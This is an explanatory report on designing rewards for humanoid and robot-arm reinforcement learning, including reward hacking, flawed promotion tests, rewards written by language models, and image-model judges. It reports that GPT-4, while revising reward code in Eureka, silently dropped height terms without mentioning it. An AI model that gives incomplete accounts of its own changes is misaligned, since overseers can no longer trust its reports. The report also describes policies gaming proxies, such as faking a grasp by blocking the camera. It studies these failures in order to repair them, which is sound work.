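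*PhoneBot* also rewards upward speed, which avoids the loophole in HumanUP's bonus for rising. A reward proportional to speed adds up to a fixed amount per metre climbed, here 0.75 points, so a hundred tiny rises earn no more than one rise of the same total height. The robot can still collect this reward repeatedly by bobbing, but each dip reduces its reward for height and stability. The joint-posture rewards are deliberately small, to avoid rewarding the robot for folding its legs into the right shape while it lies on the floor. *PhoneBot* shows a real robot standing up from a face-down start but doesn't report the number of attempts.

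HoST's height gate multiplies every term in the post-task group by 0 or 1, so the group acts somewhat like a product. This gives much of the benefit of multiplication, while the height term can still guide the robot up from the floor.

### Obstacles overhead and a return to walking

Some of HoST's outdoor failures happened when the robot hit nearby objects while standing up from a seat. Several projects in 2026 turned to such conditions, where gaining height can be a mistake.

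Under a table, a robot that raises its head as fast as possible ends up pressing against the tabletop. Any other movement may lower the head, so a reward for height alone favors continued pushing. *ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each reduction in the overlap between the robot and the obstacle, provided that the robot's contacts support it. It also penalizes poor support and stalled joints, but doesn't prescribe a path. Its policy has no camera and relies only on what the robot senses of its own body.

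A real G1 trained this way shifted its support, cleared the edge of a table and then stood up. When it was under a rigid equipment case, it tipped the case aside. It recovered in 95 of 150 attempts (63%) across seven scenes, including furniture arrangements that were not in its training. That is well below HoST's 20 out of 20, but the test was larger and harder.

*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports a similar trap without any obstacle. A simulated H1-2, a larger Unitree humanoid, got up from squatting, kneeling, sitting and lying positions in 93.4% of 10,000 trials. In most of the failures, the robot got stuck in an arrangement of contacts from which it couldn't stand up before the episode ended.

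After getting up, a robot also has to resume its task, which HoST left for later work. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) describes a robot with two wheeled legs and no arms to push with. The robot recovered in all 15 outdoor trials. When kicked over on grass, it stood up and resumed following motion commands.

*ReLoco* (2026) combines walking and recovery for a humanoid. Experimenters disturbed the real robot in ten usable trials of walking and ten of running, and it kept up or resumed the commanded motion in all of them. This count excludes attempts in which impact protection prevented further evaluation. Only four trials included a complete fall, a rise and a return to walking or running, so the 20 trials test balance more than getting up. In a separate set of 30 trials, the robot took an average of 2.64 seconds to get from the floor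 to a stable stand, less than half the time HumanUP needed. A rise therefore doesn't have to be slow to work on hardware, although the time doesn't measure how hard the motors and joints had to work.

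## A humanoid whose training statistics improved while its waist stayed twisted

A twisted waist is easier to miss than a humanoid that keeps jumping after it has stood up, because the twist changes neither the height of the head nor the lean of the torso. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports a simulated humanoid that trained with its waist turned as far as it would go, while its reward and fall rate looked good.

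Bora trained one policy for the 1.91 m tall humanoid in four stages, which took about 14 hours on a laptop. In the first stage, the policy learned to keep the robot standing while its arms moved, and to turn its torso on command. Bora then added walking at up to 2 m/s, fast arm movements, and finally leg movements that the policy had to copy from a *reference*, a prepared sequence of joint angles. He drew wrong conclusions from several measures besides the reward, including a promotion test and a measure of foot height.

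### Better numbers with a twisted waist

In one training version, Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation. The waist turned to its 45° limit and stayed there on every step. This policy had a reward of 27.4 and a fall rate of 2.8%, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for the corrected policy, so anyone choosing by these statistics would have kept the twisted one.

The usual measures of height and posture can't detect this fault. The tilt score doesn't depend on which way the torso faces, so a torso twisted 45° to one side still gets a perfect score.

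The two policies' rewards are not directly comparable, because the corrected policy is also scored on matching a particular waist angle and so has one more way to lose points. It also has to stay upright with its waist in many positions, while the twisted humanoid practises only one. This may be why the corrected policy falls more often, but Bora used a single random seed, so the difference could also be due to chance.

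A designer can easily leave a joint out of a reward. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, part of the software library that Bora built on, includes a penalty on joint acceleration that counts only the joints the designer has listed. If a joint isn't on the list, that term doesn't penalize its jerky movements.

### Why a free joint ends up at its limit

If the rest of the reward improves by b for each radian of waist twist q, and q has no penalty, then more twist always earns more reward and the best angle is the joint limit, even if b is small. The gain could be incidental. For example, a joint pressed against its stop behaves like a rigid one, which may reduce how much the policy has to do to steady the torso.

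Now add a penalty of wq². The total is bq − wq², which is highest at

q = b/2w.

The penalty keeps the waist off its limit if the penalty's weight, w, is greater than b/(2 × limit). For a limit of 45°, or 0.785 radians, w must be greater than 0.64b. The waist still doesn't return to zero, because a squared penalty is almost flat there. Keeping the twist below 5° requires a weight nine times as large as keeping it below 45°.

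This assumes that one direction of twist is better than the other. If the robot and its task are the same on both sides, twisting left gains as much as twisting right, and the gain near zero has the form aq². A squared penalty with weight w then keeps the waist straight if w is greater than a, but the waist twists fully to one side if w is smaller.

Other humanoid projects do penalise waist rotation. *HULK* (2026), which trains a humanoid to move heavy loads, penalises the square of the rotation and lists weights of 6 and 2. Even with the smaller weight, the rest of the reward would have to rise by more than 3.1 points per radian of twist to hold the waist at 45°. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* subtracts a fixed amount when the waist turns more than 1.4 radians (80°). That discourages extreme angles but would have had no effect on Bora's humanoid.

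### Commanding the angle

Bora fixed this by giving the policy a target angle for the waist and rewarding it for matching the target. A penalty on all rotation would also have straightened the waist, but it would discourage the robot from turning its torso, which it needs to do to reach for things. With a target of 34°, the first-stage policy held the torso between 28° and 36°. Bora recommends giving every motorised joint either a penalty or a target in the reward, plus a steep extra penalty near the joint's limit.

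*HERO* (2026), which trains a humanoid to grasp objects, also commands the waist. Its reward for matching the command is exp(−d²/0.05), where d is the error in radians, with a weight of 3 while the robot stands and 0.5 while it walks. An error of 10° earns 54% of the full reward. An error of 45° earns about four millionths of it, so the reward gives almost no training signal for correcting a waist that is already turned as far as it can go. The Control Suite's standing reward has the same problem when the robot is on the floor.

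Bora handled the arms differently because the policy doesn't control them. When he trained with the arms fixed, the humanoid fell as soon as an arm was out to the side, because the extra weight added to the already heavy load on a hip joint. He then moved the arms during training through rest poses, random poses and recorded sequences. The policy received the arms' positions and velocities but not the commands that moved them, so any other controller could later control the arms. In the third stage, the fast arm sequences also set the waist target. Training with them reduced the humanoid's drift from 0.37 m to 0.14 m.

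### Drifting when told to stand still

A squared penalty is nearly flat at zero, and so is the bell-shaped reward that many walking robots receive for moving at the right speed. If v is the difference between the actual and the commanded speed in metres per second, a common version is

reward = exp(−v²/0.25).

*MPC-Injection* (2026) uses the same width of 0.25 for a four-legged robot. Bora points out that when the commanded speed is zero, a robot moving at 0.2 m/s, or 12 m per minute, still gets 85% of the full reward.

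For small v, the formula is close to 1 − 4v². Its slope at zero is zero, so very slow drift barely lowers the value. Suppose drifting brings a benefit of c per m/s, perhaps because shuffling takes the robot less effort than standing motionless. The total is then about 1 − 4v² + cv, which is highest at v = c/8, so any benefit, however small, makes some drift optimal. With c = 0.5, the best speed is about 0.06 m/s, or nearly 4 m a minute.

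A bigger weight on the speed reward reduces this drift but can't eliminate it. A narrower bell also reduces it, at the cost of giving less guidance to a robot that is moving far too fast. Bora's remedy is to add a linear cost, k|v|, whenever the robot should be at rest:

| Speed when zero is wanted | Bell-shaped reward | Reward lost | Linear cost with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
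| 0.1 m/s | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.852 | 0.148 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.50 |

The linear penalty matters most at low speeds, where the bell curve is flat. If k is at least c, standing still is optimal. If k is smaller, only the remainder c − k drives the drift. Likewise, a linear penalty larger than b would hold the waist joint exactly at zero.

*Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) had already used a penalty of this form. It applies to each joint's absolute distance from its default angle, and only when the commanded speed is close to zero.

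In practice a linear penalty may leave some drift, because random variation in the robot's speed during training makes the expected penalty nearly flat around zero. Suppose the speed varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. Changing the average from 0 to 0.02 m/s then raises the expected penalty by only 0.003, compared with 0.02 if the speed didn't vary. When Bora told the first-stage policy to stand still, it drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 m/s, or 0.6 to 2.4 m per minute.

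A very large penalty can make performance worse. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) tested velocity penalties of increasing weight on seven simulated systems. With the heaviest penalty, the time for which the humanoid held its target state fell from 6.74 seconds to 0.089. With no velocity penalty, it succeeded in 99.7% of trials, but its reward also depended on its distance from a target position. That kind of reward keeps falling as the robot drifts away from the target. If the robot only has to match a speed, it can drift indefinitely with the same small penalty.

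### A promotion test that never refused

In the leg-lifting task, Bora's promotion test averaged the errors between the actual and reference joint angles over joints and time. The policy passed every check and training moved on as fast as the rules allowed, even though the hip that was supposed to raise the leg missed its target by 59°.

Averaging hides an error like this because most joints have little to do in a leg lift, and even the hip is at rest for part of the time. Let n be the number of joints, ρ the share of the time for which the hip should be raised, Δ its error during that time, and ε the average error from everything else. The test passes when

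ε + ρΔ/n ≤ τ,

where τ is the threshold. The largest miss that can pass is therefore

Δ = n(τ − ε)/ρ.

The reference that Bora gave the policy covers ten joints with 21 numbers, which are the current joint angles, the angles 0.2 seconds ahead, and a flag for whether a movement is under way. With made-up values of 5° for the threshold, 2° for the ordinary error, and half of the recording for the lift, a miss of 60° would pass the test. If the lift were shorter, an even larger miss would pass.

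Bora replaces the average with the largest error among the joints that have to move, and adds a check that the foot has left the ground. As a similar safeguard, Tao and colleagues' promotion test used the lowest of ten returns. A stricter test may be impossible for any policy to pass, so Bora sets an achievable threshold by first playing the reference on the simulated robot without a learned policy and measuring the result. He also recommends counting how often the test rejects a policy, because a test that has never rejected one provides no information.

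Even a sound test can mislead if the training software doesn't save its result. Bora had stored the curriculum level in the simulated environment instead of with the policy, so restarting from a saved policy could silently change the difficulty. Falls can then become rarer just because the tasks are easier. He now saves the level with the policy and compares policies at one fixed difficulty.

Averages have hidden the same kind of error on a real robot. *HuB* (2025) compares two policies that copy human poses on a Unitree G1. In the single-leg stand, the older policy, OmniH2O, never lifted its leg and failed all five trials, while HuB's policy succeeded in all five. Yet OmniH2O's average position error was 32.10 mm, close to HuB's 29.58 mm, and its velocity and acceleration errors were lower. The averages were similar because a one-legged stance is mostly standing still, which a robot can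 match without lifting its leg.

*HuB* also tested removing its penalty for having the wrong foot on the ground. On a simulated high kick, the success rate dropped from 100% to 62%, while the average position error rose only from 67.18 mm to 67.66 mm. Each rate comes from 100 episodes, so this is better evidence than the five real trials.

### Height from a foot that was still on the ground

Measuring the height of the foot doesn't always reveal that a policy isn't lifting its leg. In Bora's training statistics, the foot reached 61 to 69% of its target height, but it was still carrying weight. The random variation that PPO adds to its actions had tipped the foot onto its toe, and the measured point rose with the heel.

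The same geometry raised Krčah's pole and the Lego brick. If the measured point is 20 cm behind the toe and the foot tips by 30°, the point rises 10 cm, which would be two-thirds of a 15 cm target, while the toe stays on the floor.

Bora now replays the policy without random variation before he reports an outcome, and he counts a foot's height only when the foot carries no load. Raising the height threshold would be less effective, because a longer foot or a steeper tilt could still pass it. A robot that jumps with both feet would still meet the load condition, so a test for a one-legged stance should also require the other foot to stay on the ground.

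Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar test in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*. A foot counts as touching the ground when the upward force on it exceeds 5% of the robot's weight, or about 17 newtons for a 35 kg G1. A stance is clean if the supporting foot never hops, the other foot never touches the ground, and the body stays close to the reference. They ran eight published motion-copying policies on 90 simulated stances, and none of the policies produced a clean one.

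Most of those policies did stay upright. Zhou and colleagues count a fall when the robot's base drops below half its normal height or tilts by more than 1 radian, about 57°. By that measure SONIC, the strongest of the eight, fell in only 18.9% of trials. In the other 81.1% it hopped or put its raised foot down. A test based only on height and tilt would have recorded all of those trials as successes. None of the eight policies was designed for balancing on one leg, so the result is better evidence about the test than about their general quality.

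### A leg lift that no policy could balance

The reference motion for Bora's leg lift was also flawed, because it included a posture in which the humanoid could not stay balanced. A policy that copies such a motion can at best produce the closest physically possible one. That motion may have different ground contacts, such as a foot that stays down when it should be in the air.

The designer has to change the goal in this case, because the posture it requires is impossible. This differs from the two faults described so far. The policy hasn't stalled, since further search would never find the motion, and changing the reward won't make the posture possible.

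During a slow movement, a robot standing on one foot must keep its centre of mass above that foot. A humanoid that stands with its feet 25 cm apart has its centre of mass about 12 cm from the middle of either foot, so it must shift sideways before it can lift a leg. A reference recording in which only the hip and knee of one leg bend leaves out that shift. Before training begins, Bora checks the reference's balance, corrects its joint angles where necessary, and plays it without a policy. He then sends the corrected angles directly to the motors and lets the policy learn only the adjustments.

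Faster movements need a stricter test, because a centre of mass that is above the foot may be on its way out. Zhou and colleagues use the *capture point*,

ξ = c + ċ/√(g/h),

where c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, ċ its velocity, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. In a simplified model of the body as a pendulum, the robot can come to rest over its foot only if ξ lies inside the foot's outline. With h at 0.7 m, a sideways speed of 0.1 m/s moves the capture point by 2.7 cm. The G1's foot extends less than 3 cm to either side of its middle, so that speed alone can use up nearly all of the margin.

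Zhou and colleagues' own policy senses the position and velocity of its centre of mass relative to the supporting foot, and it held 89 of the 90 stances. Retrained without this information, it held only 50, although the reward still penalised a capture point near the edge of the foot. A good balance term in the reward was not enough when the policy could not sense what the term measured. Each of these comparisons rests on one training run, and although Zhou and colleagues show the real robot balancing, they did not measure its success rate.

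Other projects also check reference motions before training. *HuB* discards recordings in which the centre of mass strays more than 20 cm from the middle of the supporting foot. This filter removes only large errors, so *HuB* also lets the policy depart far from the recording. *Agility Meets Stability* (2025) goes further by generating one-legged motions for the robot's own body, with a penalty that keeps the centre of mass over the supporting foot.

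### Is the reward special?

Bora argues that engineers look for this kind of failure only in the reward, although promotion tests, evaluation statistics and reference motions are proxies "in the same formal sense". He recommends checking whatever the engineer relies on, whether or not an algorithm optimises it.

The evidence comes from one independent researcher using one simulated robot and one training seed. The robot's masses are estimates based on solid material, and its motor limits are those of the simulator. He offers the training settings on request. None of this casts much doubt on the derivations, which anyone can check, and no significance test is needed to see that the waist sits at its limit on every step. But a single series of training runs can't show how common these failures are or how well the repairs work on other robots. Results from *HuB* and from Zhou and colleagues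 support his points about averaged errors and about judging a stance by its contacts. This report has no comparable independent test of his waist and drift results.

The claim that all these proxies fail in the same sense is harder to accept. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as the breakdown of a correlation between the proxy and the true reward under optimisation. The twisted waist fits this definition, because the algorithm found it while searching for a higher reward, but one of Bora's push tests does not. He reset all the simulated robots at the same moment, so they walked in step, and each push struck every robot at the same point in its stride. The results suggested that a push of 0.5 m/s was more dangerous than one of 2 m/s. Testing more robots would not have helped, because they would have walked in step too. Bora says this error needed no optimisation. Pushing each robot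 at a random time over at least one full stride corrects the sampling mistake.

The distinction affects how much work a repair needs. Once the push times are random, the test stays repaired because training doesn't optimize against it. After a reward is corrected, the policy makes millions more attempts to increase its score, and any of them may expose another gap. A promotion test is between these two cases. The policy isn't rewarded for passing it, but if the test averages the same errors as the reward, a policy that exploits the reward will also pass the test.

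Bora's argument is stronger for evaluation statistics, because people optimise those too. A training run produces hundreds of saved policies, and someone has to choose one. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a saved policy's training reward and its rate of clean stances, so they chose by the rate of clean stances instead. Picking the best of several hundred policies makes that rate a target as well, and some of the chosen policy's lead will be luck. They guarded against this by choosing the policy on one set of 90 motions and reporting its results on another.

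## Rewards written by language models and posture judged by eye

Bora and the other designers described so far replaced failed measures with better ones they chose by hand. Researchers have also tried to take that choice away from the designer. In some projects, a language model writes the reward formula. In others, a person or an image model judges the robot by looking at it, so nobody needs a formula for height or posture.

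### Reward code from a language model

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a task description and the simulated environment's source code, without the reward code, and asked it to write a reward function in Python. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates at a time. The system trained a policy on each working candidate and scored the policy with a separate *fitness function* that people had supplied. It then gave the best candidate back to GPT-4 and asked for 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and the system ran five searches per task, so GPT-4 wrote 400 candidates for each task.

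GPT-4 received the best candidate and a record of how each reward term had changed during training. A single score can't show which term is at fault, but if a term stays flat throughout training, the algorithm probably can't improve it as written. Ma and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop such terms. When they left the record out, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

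On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, the resulting rewards produced higher fitness than those written by the human experts who had designed the tasks. But the fitness function is itself a proxy, and because the search selects for the highest fitness among 400 candidates, it favours any reward that exploits a flaw in that function. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fitness function that people can easily define, and that "running in a stable gait" is hard to express mathematically.

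### Five rounds of comments on a running humanoid

For that kind of goal, Ma and colleagues replaced the fitness function with a person who watched the trained humanoid and typed comments. The humanoid's task was to run as fast as possible.

| Round | What GPT-4 changed | What the person reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward for forward speed, with penalties for energy use and for joints at their limits | The humanoid moves by squat jumps |
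| 2 | Added terms for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for lifted feet | The legs alternate, but the torso is very low, like a duck walk |
| 3 | Doubled the upright term, added a height term and a penalty for a torso below 1.0 m | The humanoid hops on one foot |
| 4 | Added penalties for unequal use of the legs and for fast rotation | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared from the code |
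| 5 | Restored that penalty | (Final version) |

The printed code accounts for much of this. The upright term measures only the torso's tilt, so a humanoid that waddles in a deep crouch with a straight back gets the full upright reward. The term for alternating legs rewards the difference between two joint readings at the same instant. Holding one leg bent the whole time scores just as well, which may be why the next gait was a hop.

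Because of a programming error, the penalty for lifted feet counts the lifted feet of all the humanoids simulated in parallel and subtracts the same total from each one's reward, so a humanoid that jumps loses no more than one that doesn't. The penalty for unequal use of the legs is zero whenever the two joint readings add up to 1, even if one stays at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Ma and colleagues don't discuss either problem. Anyone who relied on GPT-4's explanations would have thought the reward discouraged jumping and limping.

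In round 4, GPT-4 removed both height terms without mentioning it. The penalty was restored after the person read the code and noticed it was missing, but the term that added the torso's height never came back. In round 3, the code had set the reward to −1 when the torso was below 1.0 m and then added the torso's height, so rising from 0.5 m to 0.9 m raised the reward from −0.5 to −0.1. In the final version, the reward is −1 at both heights. The penalty therefore works much like a fall limit that doesn't end the episode, and it doesn't reward a humanoid below 1.0 m for rising part of the way.

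Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people from outside the project two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with the comments and one of the humanoid trained on the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the comments, although it ran a bit slower. The automatic search had therefore produced a policy that did better at the stated task but that most viewers liked less. The test compares only one pair of policies, though, and a video doesn't show whether the robot would stay upright after a push or how much its gait strains the motors.

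The final reward still depends on torso height and tilt, the same quantities that human designers choose. The person judged the result by eye instead of using the fitness function.

### A grasp that only looked like one

Six years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had used people's judgements to produce the reward itself. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network learns to assign a reward to every step so that the sums over the clips, R₁ and R₂, predict the choices:

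probability of choosing clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If clip 1 leads by 1 point, the predicted chance that the person will choose it is 73%, and if it leads by 2 points, the chance is 88%. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the network's reward while the person keeps judging new clips.

People comparing clips of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, were told to prefer those in which it was "standing upright". The robot learned considerably better from their choices than from artificial choices computed from the task's own reward, which already included a bonus for staying upright. Christiano and colleagues think the hand-made bonus was less useful as guidance, but the human result comes from a single training run.

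A robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, compares this backflip with one learned from a reward formula that took two hours to write. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by the sum of 1, 0.3 × height and two smaller terms, so height adds no reward unless the robot is also rotating. OpenAI judged the backflip learned from the formula much less elegant.

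The same post describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged it from a single camera angle, and the policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so it only looked like a grasp.

This worked because one camera angle gives little information about depth. A hand anywhere on the line of sight between the camera and the object covers the object, and only the hand's apparent size changes with distance. If the object is 1 m from the camera and the hand is 10 cm in front of it, the hand looks 11% larger than it would at the object, which is easy to miss in a clip of one or two seconds. People who can't see the difference will choose the false grasp as often as a real one, so the network learns to give both the same reward, although covering the object takes much less skill than grasping it.

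OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth. Collecting more choices would not have helped while the two kinds of grasp looked alike. The proxy here was one person's view of a screen rather than a formula. Dharna and colleagues conclude that when human perception becomes the reward signal, optimisation can change what the person sees without teaching the robot the skill.

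More judgements do help when the network has to score behaviour it has no data on. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgements at the start of training, the network captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies.

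### Kneeling by caption

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the human judge with CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, i, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length, t. Training pulls the two lists together when the sentence describes the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

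reward = (t · i) / (|t| |i|).

To teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, the designer writes "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the computer compares this description with a picture of the humanoid at each step. The reward formula contains no joint angle or height.

One of the researchers judged the results by eye, watching 100 episodes for each pose. He counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that it held the pose throughout. The humanoid succeeded in every episode for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of episodes for putting its hands on its hips, and in none for crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues describe this evaluation as very basic and possibly biased.

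The failures probably have different causes. A humanoid with crossed arms looks much like one that is simply standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish such poses. If so, simply standing earns about as much reward as crossing its arms, and longer training won't help. The humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round, in which case no reward would produce that pose.

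The score also depends on things unrelated to posture. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%.

The size of the image model had an even sharper effect. In two training runs for each model, three smaller versions of CLIP produced no successful kneeling, while training with the largest succeeded 100% of the time. Yet the agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels improved smoothly from the smallest model to the largest, so a designer could not have predicted from this agreement alone which model would work as a reward.

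When CLIP supplies the reward, the proxy is how well a camera image matches a sentence, so it covers only what the sentence mentions and the camera shows. Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to solve many of the problems but warned that some would persist. They recommended monitoring the trained robots independently, and left open how reliable such rewards remain under optimisation.

### Reward models in 2026

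Newer systems score a whole video. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5. As of January 2026, none did well on all tasks, though later models may be better.

Lee and colleagues also trained two smaller models for this purpose. Most robot recordings show successes, so the team created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. The two models came first and fourth in the test. When the team used the larger one to provide rewards for training a real robot, the robot succeeded more often than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than with rewards from people.

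Other projects in 2026 found that vision-language models reward robots too easily. *VLAW* (2026), a method for improving robot policies with a learned simulator, tested a model that judged whether the robot had succeeded and found that it answered yes too often. Counting only yes answers with a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false successes in 40 human-labelled recordings. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose during training on a simulated nut-assembly task, but the robot never succeeded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can reverse the reward for the same movement.

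In all of these cases, someone who measured true success would notice the problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that this check misses. They told a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers and trained its policy on the score from Robometer, a reward model for robot videos. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table:

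| Training reward | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer only, simulation | Right drawer, real arm | Wrong drawer only, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score made the arm better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. Training on the score from the larger *RoboReward* model also increased both successes, by 5.9 percentage points, and wrong-drawer openings, by 11.6 points, even though Lee and colleagues had included wrong instructions in that model's training data.

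### Why a good judge can reward the wrong drawer

Robometer looks accurate on the usual test. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the policy's early attempts, the success gets the higher score 85% of the time. But most failures are attempts that achieve very little, and these are easy to recognise. Against a wrong-drawer attempt, a success gets the higher score only 54% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17% of the failures, so they hardly affect the total:

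0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85.

Bora's promotion test hid the hip's error in the same way, by averaging it with many small ones.

Training doesn't need to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. Suppose it raises the average reward but pays a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original policy. Luo and colleagues show that when this optimisation is weak, the share of attempts with a given outcome changes by a factor of about

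exp((average reward for that outcome − average reward for all attempts) / β).

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for attempts on the wrong drawer and 0.32 for all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts therefore scored 0.32 and 0.29 above the overall average, so both should become more common at nearly the same rate, while attempts that achieve little become less common.

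Designers can use this to test a reward before training. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether the wrong outcome scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues applied the test to nine combinations of task and reward, and its predictions were correct for all nine. They made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the test predicted that the wrong outcome would become more common, and the share of attempts in which the arm stacked the wrong cube then rose from 20% to 69%. The test predicted no such increase for two other arrangements, where that share fell from 18% to zero.

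The test covers only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label. It would have caught the false grasp only if the person labelling attempts could see that the hand was empty.

In Luo and colleagues' repair, the last row of the table, the simulator waits until an attempt ends, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting place, and redraws the images. Opening the wrong drawer then gets little reward, because the new images show that drawer where it started. In the initial policy's attempts, the average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

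The repair requires training in simulation, where the computer can move objects back, and it relies on the recorded positions that the image model was meant to replace. It also has no obvious equivalent for posture. A twisted waist is part of the same body that the instruction describes, and returning the waist to its starting position would hide the fault from the judge.

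## Other ways to use height and posture in training

An image model that scores a robot's pose still rewards the robot at every step for how it looks, much as a height term rewards it for where its head is. Designers can also keep the same measurements but reward changes in height instead of height itself, set a limit on tilt, or count a posture term only to the extent that it helps the task. They can also give the robot a movement to copy, or judge the finished policy by tests that are independent of the reward.

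### Paying for a change in height

Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe how a steady reward can distract a learner from its goal. The task is to ride a bicycle to a destination, and the designer adds a reward for balancing. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles and keep collecting the balancing reward. Similarly, if a kneeling humanoid earns a reward for height at every step and standing up risks a fall, the best policy may be to stay kneeling.

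Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the robot's state, called the *potential*, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step, where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The robot gains reward when its potential rises and loses reward when it falls. Over an episode, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

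[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode goes on forever and the potential stays within bounds, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

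Suppose standing earns 1 per step and everything else earns nothing. A robot kneels with its head at 0.8 m. To stand up, it has to keep its head at 0.5 m for 200 steps (four seconds at 50 steps a second), after which its head is at 1.4 m. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Extra reward | Kneeling for ever | Getting up and standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.4 |
| Head height at every step | 80 | 75.5 |
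| Head height as a potential | −0.8 | 12.6 |

The plain height reward makes kneeling the best policy, because 0.8 per step forever outweighs a late reward for standing. With height as a potential, the kneeling robot gets 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 per step, so kneeling no longer provides a steady reward. Bobbing up and down doesn't help either, because the penalty for sinking cancels the reward for rising. HumanUP's bonus for rising has no matching penalty for sinking.

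Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the physics, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves this even when the guarantee has to hold for only a much smaller set of possible physics.

### A hint that can still mislead

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but the learner may still fail to find it. In the example, the robot loses 0.305 points in a single step when it lowers its head from 0.8 to 0.5 m, and it recovers none of them for four seconds. A learner that rarely gets that far will stay on its knees, so learning stalls even though the optimum is no longer misplaced.

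Several learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding the potential-based reward leads these algorithms to make the same updates as leaving the reward alone and using the potential to set their starting estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct, though a poor guess makes training take longer.

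A better potential for getting up would measure how soon the robot can stand rather than how high its head is. Leaning forward with the feet in place would then raise the potential, even though it lowers the head. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state, because a learner could then pick the right action by looking one step ahead. But anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task. POLO's learned value function approximated these values, and a humanoid using it got up off the floor without the height reward.

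### Falls, and rewards that were wrong to begin with

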